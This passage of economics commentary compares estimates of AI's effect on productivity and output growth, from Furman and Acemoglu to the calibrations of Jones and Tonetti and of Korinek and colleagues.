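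*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, July 2026) quotes Furman's estimate that AI might have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to growth since 2019, which is small but still more than some forecasts implied. Acemoglu expected little more than that over a decade. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Furman was speaking about output per worker, which also rises when workers get more equipment. He expected growth in output per worker to rise from 1.5 per cent a year to about 2.5 per cent, and rejected the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If AI caused all of that increase, the extra percentage point a year would exceed even Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

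The dates in Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration are already wrong if taken literally. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year and has growth above 6 per cent by 2030, but American output per worker has grown by about 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. The calibration is better read as a description of what would happen if all machines began to improve like computers. If that began some number of years after 2020, income would become infinite that many years later than the calibration's date.

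The private-business calibration is much harder to test because its growth rate rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point a year, which ordinary booms and recessions would hide for decades. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues will be easier to tell apart, since by 2030 annual growth in the modest and extreme ones differs by more than 10 percentage points.
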